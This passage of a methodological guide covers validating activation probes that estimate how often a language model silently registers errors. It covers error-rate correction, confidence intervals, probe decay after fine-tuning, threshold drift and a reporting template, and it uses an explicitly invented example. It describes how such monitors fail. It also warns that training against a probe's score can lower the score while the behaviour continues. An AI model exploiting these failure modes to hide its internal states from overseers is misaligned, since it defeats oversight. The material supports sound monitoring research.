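The corrected estimate is that the model registered 39 percent of the errors. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. They also give an approximate variance, which takes account of the samples used to measure the error rates:

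$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{h(1-h)}{m_1}}{(h-f)^2}$$

With $n = 1000$ real outputs, $m_0 = 200$ planted controls and $m_1 = 100$ planted positives, the 95 percent interval runs from about 30 to 48 percent. Uncertainty in the hit rate contributes more than half of the variance, so planting more positives would narrow the interval most.

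This interval assumes that the outputs are independent, but several may come from one session. The team can account for this by resampling whole sessions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole scientific papers instead of the pairs of reviewers' comments within them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) also warns against mixing units, so the team should not use error rates measured per output to correct a flagged rate measured per session.

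### Why transfer to natural cases is the weakest link

The correction works even if the state is much more common in the planted cases than in real use. But as Lee and colleagues explain, it assumes the hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both. The next table keeps the flagged rate at 26 percent and the false-alarm rate at 4 percent, and changes only the hit rate on natural cases.

| Hit rate on natural cases | Estimated share of errors that the model registered |
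|---|---|
| 90% | 26% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 45% | 54% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 26% | 100% |

If the probe detects natural cases half as often as planted ones, the estimate rises from 39 to 85 percent. We can't tell from the flagged rate which row is right, because a good probe for a fairly common state and a poor probe for a very common one would both flag 26 percent. The statistical interval of 30 to 48 percent does not include this uncertainty.

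A lower hit rate also makes the estimate less stable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. One extra percentage point of flags raises the estimate by 1.8 points at a hit rate of 60 percent, and by 3.8 points at a hit rate of 30 percent.

The rates probably differ, because planted facts may be easier to detect than ordinary knowledge and because detection can vary a lot between kinds of text, as it did for the readouts Donnelly and colleagues tested. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes a similar point about content moderation, where error rates from a convenient validation set are misleading if the real cases are harder.

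The false-alarm rate is easier to check on natural data than the hit rate. The team can run the probe on correct outputs that the model has no reason to doubt, such as the contents of a file it has just written. The probe could still raise more false alarms on errors that the model overlooked than on these outputs. Checking the hit rate requires natural cases in which the model certainly registered an error, and the team has no labels to identify them.

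Sessions in which the model wrote that it doubted an output come closest. Suppose there are 80 of these, and the probe flags 36 of them from the output alone, before the model wrote its remark. The hit rate is then 45 percent, and the estimate becomes 54 percent. Errors the model registered but didn't mention may be less obvious to it, so even 45 percent could be too high for the cases the company cares about.

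The team can also report a minimum that doesn't require the hit rate. Since no hit rate exceeds 100 percent,

$$\pi \ge \frac{r - f}{1 - f} = \frac{0.22}{0.96} \approx 0.23$$

If the false-alarm rate is at most 4 percent, the model registered at least 23 percent of the errors, apart from sampling error. If the natural false-alarm rate is 10 percent, the minimum falls to 18 percent.

### What small samples allow

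Suppose that the team had planted only 50 controls and the probe had flagged none of them. It would be tempting to report a false-alarm rate of zero. But the formula used earlier for steering trials without a success gives an upper 95 percent limit of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

A true rate of about 6 percent is therefore still possible. Medical researchers use the shortcut $3/n$ for this upper limit, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. The team would need about 300 controls without a false alarm to lower the limit to 1 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* covers other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the limit for 50 clean controls is 8.8 percent.

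The false-alarm rate matters more when the probe flags fewer outputs. If the probe flags 26 percent of outputs and has a 60 percent hit rate, raising the false-alarm rate from 0 to 6 percent lowers the estimate from 43 to 37 percent. If it flags 5 percent at the same hit rate, the estimate is 8 percent with no false alarms, but with a 6 percent false-alarm rate every flag could be false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* calculates that when a state occurs once in a thousand cases, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false.

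Finding no flags in real sessions is also weak evidence when the probe misses many cases. If it flags none of 50 outputs, the true flag rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent. With a hit rate of 30 percent and no false alarms, the model could have registered as many as 19 percent of the errors.

### When a validation expires

A validation applies to only one version of the target model. Dingeto fitted probes to small language models and then continued to train the models. Within 1,500 steps, the unchanged probes performed near chance, although the activations still contained the information the probes had read.

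Dingeto restored the probes by realignment, which translates the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. It runs the same texts through both versions to get pairs of activations, $h_i$ from the old model and $h'_i$ from the new one. It then fits a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \|A h'_i + c - h_i\|^2$$

The old probe then reads $A h' + c$ instead of $h'$. This requires no labels, and about 7,000 pairs were enough to restore the probes in all nine cases tested. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the lost performance.

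Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found the same problem and the same remedy in two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained the probes with labels to detect properties such as harmful requests and private information. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 percent of cases, whatever the type. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases. Realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a case as repaired if the probe regained half of the lost AUC or reached 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes deteriorated after fine-tuning on refusals, but not to a similar degree after quantization alone.

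A probe's threshold can stop working after a model update even when its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. After one update, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. After another update, the hit rate fell from 74 to 37 percent with almost no change in AUC.

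In the invented case, if the false alarm rate rose from 4 to 15 percent, the correct estimate would be $(0.26 - 0.15)/(0.60 - 0.15)$, or 24 percent. A team that did not notice the rise would still report 39 percent.

Realignment didn't reliably fix the threshold. With one common way of fitting the map, Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate was still off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in the nine cases where they report this repair. The stored prompts also make it easy to detect when an update has shifted the false-alarm rate. Comparing how many of them crossed the threshold before and after an update caught 94 percent of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUC caught 2 percent.

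Realignment also can't recover information that the model no longer holds in readable form. A validator can check for this by fitting a new probe to the updated model. Realignment may help if the refitted probe works and the frozen one doesn't, but it probably won't if both fail. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed frozen and refitted probes through later stages of training and found that their accuracies changed differently.

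A successful repair doesn't update the planted hit rate, which was measured on copies of the old model. The team therefore decides in advance how much of the validation to repeat after each kind of change.

| Change | What to repeat at a minimum |
|---|---|
| Quantization | Count the flags on stored controls |
| New system prompt, chat format or layout of tool outputs | Competing features, then the false-alarm rate |
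| New tools or programming languages | Baselines and changed situations on the new material |
| Fine-tuning or further reinforcement learning | Realignment, a new threshold, and planted cases in copies of the updated model |
| New base model | Every check, with a newly fitted probe |
| Training that rewards or penalises the probe's score | Every check, with a newly fitted probe |
| A sudden, unexplained change in the flagged rate | Stored controls first, then competing features |

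Training on the probe's score needs the most caution because the score can fall while the behaviour continues. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns of this for frozen probes.

### Matching results to claims

The next table lists the strongest claim each pattern of results supports. The claims apply only to the model version and kinds of input tested.

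| Results | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|
| Low held-out loss and stable runs, with no other checks | The probe follows some property that varies consistently within the pairs |
| The score follows a feature added at random | The probe responds to that feature |
| No tested competitor explains the score, but a text-only predictor does as well | The activations contain information that a reader could also infer from the text |
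| The score changes as predicted between matched situations, but its error rates are unknown | The score can compare groups of cases, but cannot settle individual ones |
| The probe succeeds where the text cannot settle the answer, but an intervention does no more than its control | The activations carry information about this model's own state, and use is not established |
| An intervention does more than its controls, but nobody has tested competing features | The model uses something along this direction, and its meaning is open |
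| Every check succeeds, but the error rates come only from planted cases | The model represents and uses the state in the cases tested, and its natural frequency remains uncertain |
| Every check succeeds, and natural cases give similar error rates | The model represents and uses the state, and the corrected rate is a reasonable estimate of its frequency |

The invented probe belongs in the fifth row, and its evidence of privileged information comes only from planted facts.

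### A reporting template

A report needs five entries. They are filled in here for the invented probe.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the tested version of the model, a score above 0.8 indicates that the activations mark a yes-or-no tool output as wrong. The model registered an estimated 39 percent of 1,000 unmentioned errors if the planted error rates carry over, and at least 23 percent if only the false-alarm rate does. |
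| Rivals tested | Bad news, unexpected outputs, a reviewer's opinion, inference from the text |
| Controls | Neutral comments, a text-only model from another family, a direction fitted to mismatched pairs, 200 outputs that agreed with planted facts |
| Failures | The first probe followed the reviewer. The text-only model tied with the second probe on ordinary outputs. Removing the probe's direction did no more than removing the control direction. |
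| Untested conditions | Outputs without a clear opposite, the hit rate on errors that the model registers but does not mention, later versions of the model |
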